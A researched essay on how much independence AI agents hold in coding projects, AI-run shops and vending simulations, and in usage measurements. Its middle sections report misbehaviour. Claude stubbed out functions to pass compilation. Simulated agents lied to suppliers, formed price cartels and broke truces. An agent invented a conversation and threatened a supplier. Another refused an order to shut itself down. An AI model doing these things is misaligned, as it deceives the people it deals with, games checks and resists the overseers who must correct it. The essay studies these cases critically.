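Cursor opened its long-running agents to paying customers in February 2026 (*Expanding our long-running agents research preview*). In a later version, planners do all the planning and leave the coding to workers. The Decoder reports that Cursor divides the roles mainly because a single agent loses track when it has to keep both the overall goal and the current task in mind. So the workers' narrow objectives are mostly a way to cope with limited context, and Cursor might widen them if models got better at long jobs.

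### A compiler without a lead agent

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes an experiment with even less hierarchy. He had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into instructions a processor can run. It had to be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He reports that the work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build Linux for three families of processor.

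The project had no lead agent. A short script restarted each agent whenever it finished, always with the same prompt. Agents claimed tasks by writing a text file to a shared folder, and if two claimed the same one, the version-control software forced the second to choose again. Each agent chose its own tasks, usually what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem.

Carlini's prompt instructed the agents, in effect, to keep going until the compiler was perfect. That goal can't be reached, and the script had no exit, much like the original Ralph loop, although one agent ended its own loop by accidentally killing the process. Carlini also gave some agents standing roles with no natural end, such as making the compiler faster or improving the design of its code. Here the agents did receive an open-ended objective, because a person wrote it into their prompt, but they worked in containers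 without internet access and each session dealt with a limited task.

Carlini kept control mainly through tests, which took most of his effort. He warns that the tests have to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. At first, each agent could pick a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests, the agents moved on to compiling small open-source programs.

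Compiling the Linux kernel was harder to divide among the agents, because all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler for the rest. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it didn't, the agents could hand more files back to GCC to narrow the search. Different agents could then fix different bugs, but only because a person had redesigned the milestones.

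A flat structure worked tolerably here and badly at Cursor. One likely reason is that failing tests provided many separate tasks with clear end points, while building a browser from scratch did not. The teams also used different models and numbers of agents, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

The compiler passed its main test but was still unfinished. To start on ordinary PC processors, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit code no larger than 32 kilobytes. Claude's version was over 60 kilobytes, so the compiler calls GCC for that part. Carlini calls this cheating, and found that the compiler's output ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. The compiler engineer Chris Lattner reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Willison highlighted Lattner's point that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

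### How a test suite became Bun's finish line

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors behind Bun's crashes. The original had 535,496 lines, and he estimates that a port by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised a port that took 11 days and about $165,000 of model use at list prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a pre-release model, so he has an interest in the result.

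Sumner himself decided to port everything at once and to have the new code follow the old as closely as a mechanical translation would. He calls everything else "tactics". He then discussed the translation rules with Claude for about three hours, and Claude wrote them up as a guide. Sumner tried the process on three of the 1,448 files.

The port itself used about 50 of the dynamic workflows described earlier, with up to 64 agents working at once. In a typical loop, one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults in it and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, which reduces the risk of a model favouring its own work. Claude wrote the loops at Sumner's request and edited them when he spotted a problem.

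The project's end point already existed in Bun's test suite, which makes over a million checks. The suite is written in TypeScript and tests what Bun does, so it works whether Bun itself is in Zig or Rust. Let *f(s)* be the number of failing tests when the code is in state *s*. This is a whole number that can't go below zero, so the work has a definite end:

finished = (*f(s)* = 0 on every platform) and (no tests removed or skipped)

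Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner's underlying aim, a more stable Bun, had no end point because software can nearly always crash less often. The test suite let him give the agents a bounded task that served this aim.

The second half of the condition matters because agents can satisfy a test without doing the work. When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, Claude replaced functions that wouldn't with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions so the reviewers would reject such workarounds. Before accepting the port, he also checked that the tests were really running.

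Even so, 19 known faults got through, since a test suite defines success only for the behaviour somebody thought to test. In one, the port put a necessary operation inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so a feature worked for developers but failed in the version meant for users. In another, a placeholder value cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

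Sumner also decided what to do with the finished port. He began it as a week-long trial, and in a 5 May comment quoted in *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, he wrote that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". Nine days later he merged it into Bun's main code. The agents could have done the same work whether or not he meant to keep it. Claude Code has run on the port since June, and Willison found evidence of this in his own installation.

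### An orchestrator at work on a theorem

Mathematical software can provide an even stricter test. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in its language. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes how agents translated a theorem from quantum physics into Lean between February and June 2026.

The theorem concerns matrix-product states, which describe a chain of *N* quantum particles with one matrix *Aⁱ* for each possible state *i* of a particle. To find the weight of any particular arrangement of the chain, physicists multiply the matching matrices and take the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Different matrices can produce the same weights. For matrices in a certain standard form, the theorem says that *A* and *B* agree for every length *N* exactly when one invertible matrix *X* satisfies

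*Bⁱ* = *X Aⁱ X*⁻¹ for every *i*.

The researchers chose this theorem and asked an orchestrator, itself a language model, to prove it. They first supplied a review article, then added the original papers because the article contained too little of the proof. The orchestrator divided the argument into tasks, and for each one it chose a type of subagent, wrote instructions, attached notes from earlier work and assigned files. Before a hard proof, it usually sent a cheap "scout" to search Lean's library for existing results. If the scout's memo looked promising, the orchestrator passed it to a more expensive proof writer. It also ran three to five subagents at once on separate files, merged their changes and checked that everything still compiled.

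Lu and colleagues say they neither enforced nor hinted at these patterns, but at least the published version of their prompt contains fairly strong hints. It tells the orchestrator to delegate independent lemmas simultaneously and to search the library before assigning any proof. The orchestrator accounted for 43 per cent of the recorded cost of $20,206, more than the proof writers. Its sessions cost about $40 each, compared with $8 for a proof writer's, because they carried so much context.

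Lu and colleagues divide the decisions into tactical and strategic ones. Agents made the tactical decisions, choosing which known results to use, when to abandon an approach and how to break up an argument. They found an unusual way to prove a special case because the library already contained the necessary algebra. People decided whether the formal statement was the theorem they had meant, which Lean can't check.

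That second decision turned out to matter a great deal. Early on, the agents assumed two conditions at once:

Σ *Aⁱ*(*Aⁱ*)† = *I* and Σ (*Aⁱ*)†*Aⁱ* = *I*

Here † means swapping rows with columns and taking complex conjugates, and *I* is the identity matrix. One can make either condition hold, but generally not both, so the agents had proved a theorem about a much smaller class of matrices. Elsewhere, they assumed that a factor would converge as the chain grew, but in one simple case that factor is 1 + (−1)ᴺ, which alternates between 0 and 2.

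The researchers caught such errors by reading the "blueprint", a 150-page version of the mathematics written for people. Separate review agents helped them compare it with the original papers. Six rounds of review each found 10 to 30 issues. The researchers pointed out what was wrong with a statement and left the repair to the agents. They also had to deal with tangents, including about 2,000 lines of code on meaningless cases such as a chain with no particles.

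The orchestrator's instructions also involve models in stating objectives. Before complex work, the orchestrator should record the objective, the approach and a stopping condition "for approval". At the end of a session, it should consult another agent about which follow-up tasks are worth taking on. It is less clear who controls the budget, because in one passage of the paper the orchestrator chooses between cheap and expensive models, and in another the human supervisor does.

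| Project | Chose the project | Set the milestones | Split the work | Accepted the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | Cursor's staff | Planner agents | Planners and sub-planners | Judge agent after each cycle |
| C compiler | Carlini | Carlini, mostly through tests | Each agent chose its own task, some within roles Carlini set | Tests, then Carlini's own evaluation |
| Bun port | Sumner | Sumner, one workflow after another | Workflows that Claude wrote | The test suite, then Sumner |
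| Theorem | The researchers | Orchestrator, with corrections from people | Orchestrator | Lean for the proofs, people for the statements |

### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

All four projects had a target that people could describe in advance, but research often doesn't. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype measure of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does, which it calls the R&D Automation Index. It rates work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives these definitions:

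- At AL0, AI has no part in the work.
- At AL3, "collaborates", it can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, it works without people, which includes identifying the problem, developing and testing a solution, and deploying it.

Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic rated more than 90 per cent of the August work at AL3 or above and none at AL5, so at least 64 per cent was at AL3, where people still direct the work closely.

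Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models made the ratings. It acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The records may also miss some human direction, such as decisions researchers make over lunch. Rating errors alone probably don't explain such a large rise, but the exact share is much less certain.

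OpenAI, also describing its own work, reports a similar division of labour. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it says it has reached its target of an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It says people direct this work and still set the company's research priorities.

An outside test suggests why people's judgement still matters. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can complete every practical step of a study and still produce research that a specialist rejects, much as the theorem agents could prove the wrong statement and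 still pass Lean's checks.

### Aims or only methods?

Anthropic's definition of "leads" suggests that Claude mostly chooses methods. Work at AL4 starts from a person's prompt, and the AI identifies the problem only at AL5. The four projects fit this reading, since no agent chose to build a browser or port Bun. Drexler similarly expected capable systems to plan and manage work toward goals that people set.

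The published definition doesn't support a claim that Claude sets Anthropic's research agenda, though news reports sometimes suggest this. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* describes Claude as "directing" over a quarter of the work, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes that share as "driven by" Claude.

Leading a project still arguably involves some choice of aims, because a high-level prompt leaves so much open. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out why a model's training sometimes becomes unstable. Claude may decide what counts as unstable, which runs to compare and which odd result to spend another week on. These are methods for answering the researcher's question, but each also becomes an objective for the subagents that carry it out. In the theorem project, agents pursued a narrower result than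 anyone had asked for, and many later lemmas depended on it. Choices like these could gradually determine what a laboratory studies, even if no one gives a model an open-ended goal.

Models may also be getting better at such choices. gentic.news, summarising Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), reports that the best model picked a better next step in research sessions than the human did 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. These figures cover only judgement within a session. According to the same summary, people are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends.

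For now, the definition and the documented projects support the first reading better. The second describes a real way for people to lose some control over an objective, but in the cases where we can see it happening, people noticed and corrected it because they could compare the work with something they already had, the old version of Bun for Sumner and a published theorem for Lu and colleagues.

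When a model writes a plan and a person approves it, the approval is a real decision if the person knows what they want and can refuse. Claude typed the guide for the port, but that doesn't make the port Claude's idea. Sumner discussed the translation rules at length, read the guide and changed the process when its output was poor.

However, a plan also determines which options the person considers, and approving it takes much less effort than checking it. A plan for the theorem that included the two incompatible conditions might well have looked like routine preparation. Suppose the bicycle shop's manager asks an agent what to improve next and accepts its first suggestion. She has the authority to say no, but the objective has effectively come from the model. If she had already decided she wanted a faster checkout, she would have a reason to reject a plan to redesign the product pages.

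Original research is often closer to the first situation, since nobody can write a complete test for a discovery in advance. It would help to know how often people doing such research reject or substantially change a model's proposals. If they almost never do, the model may anticipate what they want very well, or they may have stopped checking. The 10 to 30 issues in each of the theorem project's reviews are at least evidence that those researchers were still checking.

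## Agents told to run a business for profit

The owner of the bicycle parts shop could skip her manager and tell an agent to raise profit. Her open-ended aim would then be in the agent's own instructions, and the agent would choose its own tasks. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems, have tried this arrangement since 2025, first with an agent selling items from an office fridge. Andon Labs later opened a shop and a café, and it also tests agents in simulated businesses. In the real businesses, the agents have mostly been too generous or too careless to make much money. In the simulations, recent models have lied and fixed prices to increase profit.

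### The shop in Anthropic's office

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* described how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic told the agent that it owned a vending machine, that its task was "to generate profits from it", and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published part of the instructions does not specify how much profit would be enough.

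The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack. The customers were real and paid real money. Claudius could pay Andon Labs an hourly fee to restock the shelves. Its email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs also played the wholesaler without telling it.

Claudius lost money. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and charged $3 for Coke Zero that employees could get for free from a nearby fridge. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although by one employee's estimate they made up 99 per cent of its customers. After that employee pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within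 days.

At the end of March 2025, Claudius also invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after noticing that the date was 1 April. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

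Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to give customers what they asked for. If so, the agent had two aims and often put helpfulness ahead of profit. An agent that pursued only profit, as Omohundro's chess robot pursues only winning, would have taken the $85 profit on the Irn-Bru.

### A manager above the shopkeeper

A December instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. The business expanded to New York and London, and a second agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise.

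Anthropic also put a manager agent, Seymour Cash, above Claudius. Cash had a tool for setting objectives, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back. In one message, Cash set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, required its approval for every financial decision and ruled out margins below 50 per cent. The same message understated the remaining gap to the target by about $64.

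Cash delegated to Claudius as a lead agent does to a worker, except that Cash's own job had no end point. It turned the general demand for profit into targets that Claudius could meet. Cash, a model, was doing what the human manager does in the bicycle shop, and it could set another target the following week without a person asking for one.

Cash wasn't very good at the job. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up all the revenue from a sale. Cash approved roughly eight out of nine requests to go easy on customers and refused more than a hundred. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages until morning about "eternal transcendence".

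Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared during this phase, but Anthropic suspects the shop improved "in spite of the CEO". The models, tools and instructions also changed, so comparing results before and after can't isolate the CEO's effect. Anthropic gives more credit to a rule that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering a request. It also thinks Clothius helped more than Cash because Clothius had a separate job, while Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

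Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers, so that it had to check with a person before buying anything. People also stepped in when the agents were about to make a mistake. Both agents had approved a contract to fix the price of onions months ahead when an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a customer as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the manager's name, employees persuaded Claudius to announce that their colleague Mihir was now chief executive, and the project's overseers had to restore Cash to the job.

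Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test a similar pair of agents. According to Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, this Claudius started with $1,000 and later got permission to place its own orders of up to $80. About 70 journalists could use it, and one spent some 140 messages talking it into a free-for-all. In a reporter's first-hand account, republished by To Vima, the agent gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes". The journalists also staged a boardroom coup against Cash. Anthropic had wanted the journalists to attack the agents, so the losses are weak evidence of what would happen with ordinary customers, but they show how easily other people could get the agents to abandon the owner's aim.

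### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, on 10 April 2026. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the company told an agent called Luna to do whatever it wanted with the space and turn a profit. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the shop had a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and that Luna had $100,000 and a corporate credit card.

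Luna, which runs on a Claude model, found contractors, interviewed job candidates, hired two shop assistants and chose the stock. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, describes a constant supply of candles and an order of 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers that were meant for the staff toilet but ended up on sale. Scheduling mistakes closed the shop for several days.

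The shop had lost about $13,000 when Bloomberg reported on it, according to the summary in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. By Luna's calculation, the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, and the rent alone comes to about $250. In September, a visitor from the local news site SFGATE found the shop without customers and losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

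Luna also forgot its own decisions. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that someone first had to remind it of the policy it had written. The delay suggests that Luna was not pursuing profit relentlessly.

The founders' claims go further than this record. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told a business conference in June that agents were running real businesses without a human decision-maker. Each business has a lead agent acting as chief executive, with subagents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. But Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay, and its human team handles personnel matters. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post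 in the agent's voice, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day but taking broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board". An agent's description of its own independence isn't strong evidence either way, and a log of who decided what would be much better.

The company's café in Stockholm has an agent called Mona. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) quotes Andon Labs's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested a high-speed oven in which the eggs would probably have exploded. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame". The café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, according to Lichtenberg.

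### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs had built a simulated version of the job before Claudius ran its first fridge. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent searched the web for suppliers and emailed them. A subagent stood in for the person who stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Another model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated sales from prices, weather and the day of the week. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The agent's score was the value of its cash and stock at the end.

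The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing, and on average every model stopped selling before the run ended. This usually happened because an agent wrongly assumed that a delivery had arrived, found nothing to stock and got sidetracked.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded by declaring its business closed. It then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Whenever a model replied without using a tool, the software prompted it to continue its mission, and Claude answered that the business was dead and no mission could continue. It still had most of its $500. Claude closed the business itself, whereas Omohundro's argument would lead one to expect an agent to resist a shutdown.

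External pressure may also have helped weaker models. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, it didn't sell more and often waited for the next day. It showed little persistence, even though its instructions gave it an unlimited goal.

Newer models keep going for longer. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the bank balance on the last day, averaged over five runs. Futurism reports just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182, according to TechFeed. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000. Opus 5 earned about 18 per cent of that. Petersson has said he doesn't think humans could do much better at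 running the office vending machine. This is hard to reconcile with his company's estimate, though the two settings differ.

Andon Labs also runs an Arena in which several agents compete and can email each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won the July round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 (about $7,000) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (about $3,200). Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5's result in this contest as $11,182, but that seems to be its score from the solo test.

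### Lies, cartels and refunds

Andon Labs, in slides for a talk at the developer conference AI Engineer (2026), describes its method as creating incentives without forcing the model to misbehave, but several models still misbehaved.

The agents misled suppliers, among others. Claude Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it bought only from them, although it had also ordered from their competitors, and got a 40 per cent discount, according to Claude World, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's models. Opus 5 made up rival quotes to bargain with, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

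The models also tried to control their rivals. Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors into a price-fixing agreement. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer dependent on it for supplies. This plan comes closer to acquiring power as a means to an end than anything in the real shops.

Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account, in which every agent was buying drinks for $1.50 and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once its rivals had agreed, Sol charged $2.14. This cut its profit on each bottle from 65 cents to 64, so undercutting them increased its total profit if sales rose by more than about 1.6 per cent. Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 at one point recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later moved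 toward similar schemes.

Customers fared little better. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, or about $1.42 per simulated year. That looks tiny, but judging it requires knowing how many complaints were justified.

An instruction to maximise the balance doesn't always produce this conduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier models and showed no deception that the company could find. It also earned less. However, Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics. Altman has an interest in the comparison, but if he is right, a model can win without cheating.

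These results may not carry over to real shops. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may treat a lie to a supplier as a move in a game. The real shops also used different models, and their customers were people making friendly requests. So it isn't clear whether newer models would be ruthless in a real shop, or whether Claudius would have been less generous in a simulation.

### Does the objective end?

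Each of these agents worked under limits that its instruction to make money didn't contain.

| Case | Objective | Time | Money | What people kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | Generate profits | About a month | Bankrupt below $0 | Physical work and the power to end the trial |
| Office shops, second phase | Profit, through the manager's targets | Many months | Human check before purchases | The same, plus rescues from bad deals |
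| Vending-Bench 2 | Highest possible balance | One simulated year | $500 to start | Nothing during a run |
| Andon Market | Turn a profit | Three-year lease | $100,000 and a credit card | Employment, pay and questions to the Board |

Strictly speaking, the simulation's objective is bounded, because a year contains a limited number of customers and so there is a highest possible balance. But the agent can't determine when it has reached that balance, so it always has a reason to look for another dollar. The deadline removes only its reasons to keep running after the last day or to collect resources that would be useful only after that.

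A deadline can make an agent behave worse. Suppose a $3.50 refund keeps a customer who brings in $1 of profit a week. The refund pays for itself if at least four weeks remain, but an agent trying only to maximize its final balance would refuse it in the last three. A shopkeeper who expects to stay in business has no such cutoff. Limiting an agent's time reduces the pressure to survive, but it can also remove a reason to treat people well.

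"Turn a profit" is more ambiguous. One dollar of profit would literally satisfy it, but Luna's job clearly continues after the first profitable week. The limits come from outside the objective. If Luna had to pay the rent from its $100,000, the money would last about 13 months without sales, and Andon Labs can close the shop at any time. Neither limit sets how much profit is enough, but both apply even if Luna ignores its instructions.

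The owner can close the shop only if the agent allows it or can't prevent it. In a trial at *Fortune*, a staff member asked Vendo, an Andon Labs agent, to terminate itself and hand control to a person, and it refused. The refusal resembles the resistance to shutdown that Omohundro predicted, but it could also have been a sensible precaution against customers trying to close the shop. The staff were trying to trick Vendo, which had also rejected their forged letter on hotel notepaper. A better test would be for Andon Labs to give the order itself, though even then a refusal wouldn't keep Vendo running if the company could switch off the software.

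### Demonstration or handover

The real shops can reasonably be treated as demonstrations. Andon Labs says it has no plans for a chain of AI-run stores and wants to find out what agents can and can't do. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing the start-up behind it. Either way, a shop that loses money can still give its owner research results or publicity. Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit, but the firm's own aims don't depend on that profit, so Andon Market is poor evidence that ordinary companies are giving agents their open-ended aims.

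A company has to do very little to give an agent an open-ended objective. In the office shop, it took one sentence in the instructions, and a manager agent could then produce new targets indefinitely. These shops are rudimentary versions of the profit-maximising autonomous corporations that Drexler warned about, but they lack competence and freedom from constraint. The simulation scores suggest that competence is improving, and researchers are building more tests of this kind. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulated online shops, a supermarket and a cross-border seller among benchmarks that judge an agent mainly by its accumulated economic results.

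Owners control the constraints, which can hold the business back. Having a person check every purchase slows the business down, and a guaranteed wage prevents the agent from saving money on staff. Andon Labs can accept both because it learns even from a shop that fails. In September 2026 it announced that it was opening its platform to others, and a customer who needs the shop to make money would have more reason to remove these constraints.

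## How much independence agents are given in practice

Andon Labs gives its agents more freedom than most people give theirs. Researchers have studied what ordinary users allow by analysing usage records, surveying developers and grading products by the role they leave to the user. Most of this evidence is about how agents carry out their work, with much less about who chose that work.

### What the measurements capture

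| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a run | How long the agent went on before stopping | Whether it was busy, and whose target it had |
| Approvals | Whether someone had to agree to an action | Whether that person read the request |
| Interruptions | How often someone stepped in | Whether anyone was watching the rest of the time |
| Steps per instruction | How much work one request sets off | How much each step matters |
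| User's role | What the product lets the user do | What the user actually does |

Run length and the number of approvals and interruptions don't measure whether an agent chose its own aim. Suppose the bicycle shop's coding agent works for 45 minutes to bring the checkout under two seconds, while another agent spends 45 minutes on a project it picked for itself after reading the shop's accounts. Both could have the same number of approvals and interruptions, even though the first agent chose only its methods. An agent can also suggest its own project and then need the manager's approval for every step.

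Researchers can also examine an agent's code instead of its usage records. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score orchestration code on its possible impact and the oversight it allows. The code can show which actions need approval, but it often doesn't contain the objective, which a user types in later.

### Anthropic's records

The most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It combines complete Claude Code sessions with a sample of 998,481 individual tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API.

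The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has fallen somewhat since mid-January. Anthropic suggests this is because a rapidly growing user base changed the mix of sessions and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

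Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it runs, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

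That seems plausible, but Claude Code requires manual approval by default, so newcomers start there regardless of preference. People who dislike working with agents may also give up before their 750th session. The average would then rise even if no individual user became more trusting.

Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35 per cent of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Only 5 per cent were to change the requirements.

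In the API sample, 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 calls, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on highly complex ones.

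Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The 73 per cent is therefore an upper bound, although people may also review work later, outside the records. Anthropic could see only individual API calls, not whole sessions, so it could miss harm that arose from a series of harmless-looking calls. All the calls come from one provider's customers, and nearly half are for software engineering.

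Claude also rated the calls for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine checks on a system's health averaged 8.0, and cryptocurrency trading for profit averaged 7.7. The health checks are a standing duty, but each check ends. Trading for profit has no natural end point, though Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real. The scores are close because the scale measures independence from human instructions, not whether the objective ends.

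### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) more directly addresses the question of who holds the objective. It used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and 20 per cent of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

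The planning category combines several of the six decisions. Suppose a session has ten planning decisions and Claude makes three. The user's share is 70 per cent whether Claude's three decisions all concern the approach, leaving the objective to the user, or include the completion condition, which determines where the work ends.

Each prompt led to about ten agent actions on average. The average was 12 in sessions that Anthropic rated as expert, where the user showed a firm grasp of the problem, and five in novice sessions. People who know what they want can apparently leave the agent alone for longer.

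These figures leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. Non-interactive use includes scheduled jobs and automated pipelines, which presumably get the least supervision.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, broadly in line with Anthropic's figures. The agent delegated at least one task to a subagent in 48 per cent of Claude Code sessions.

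The two datasets differ on who stops the work. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns, while users interrupted 4.5 per cent. Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46 per cent of prompts. They kept doing so about as often in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. The share of such sessions grew from under 20 per cent in February to over 50 per cent in recent months. However, these developers are early adopters who chose to share their work, and language models labelled much of the data.

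### Companies' own figures

Jellyfish sells software for measuring how engineering teams work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports that the median Claude Code session lasted one minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. In 83 per cent of the longest turns, a person was involved for 30 per cent of the time or less. This is partly because Jellyfish ends a turn when the user next types something, so a very long turn can hardly contain much human activity.

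Some of the longest runs involved little work. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automatic build and test process to finish, and another repeated a scheduled check every ten minutes. The 99.9th percentile run length for the newer model Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after release, then settled near 90, within the range of 70 to 100 that the previous model had already reached, although Jellyfish Research credits Opus 4.7 with longer runs.

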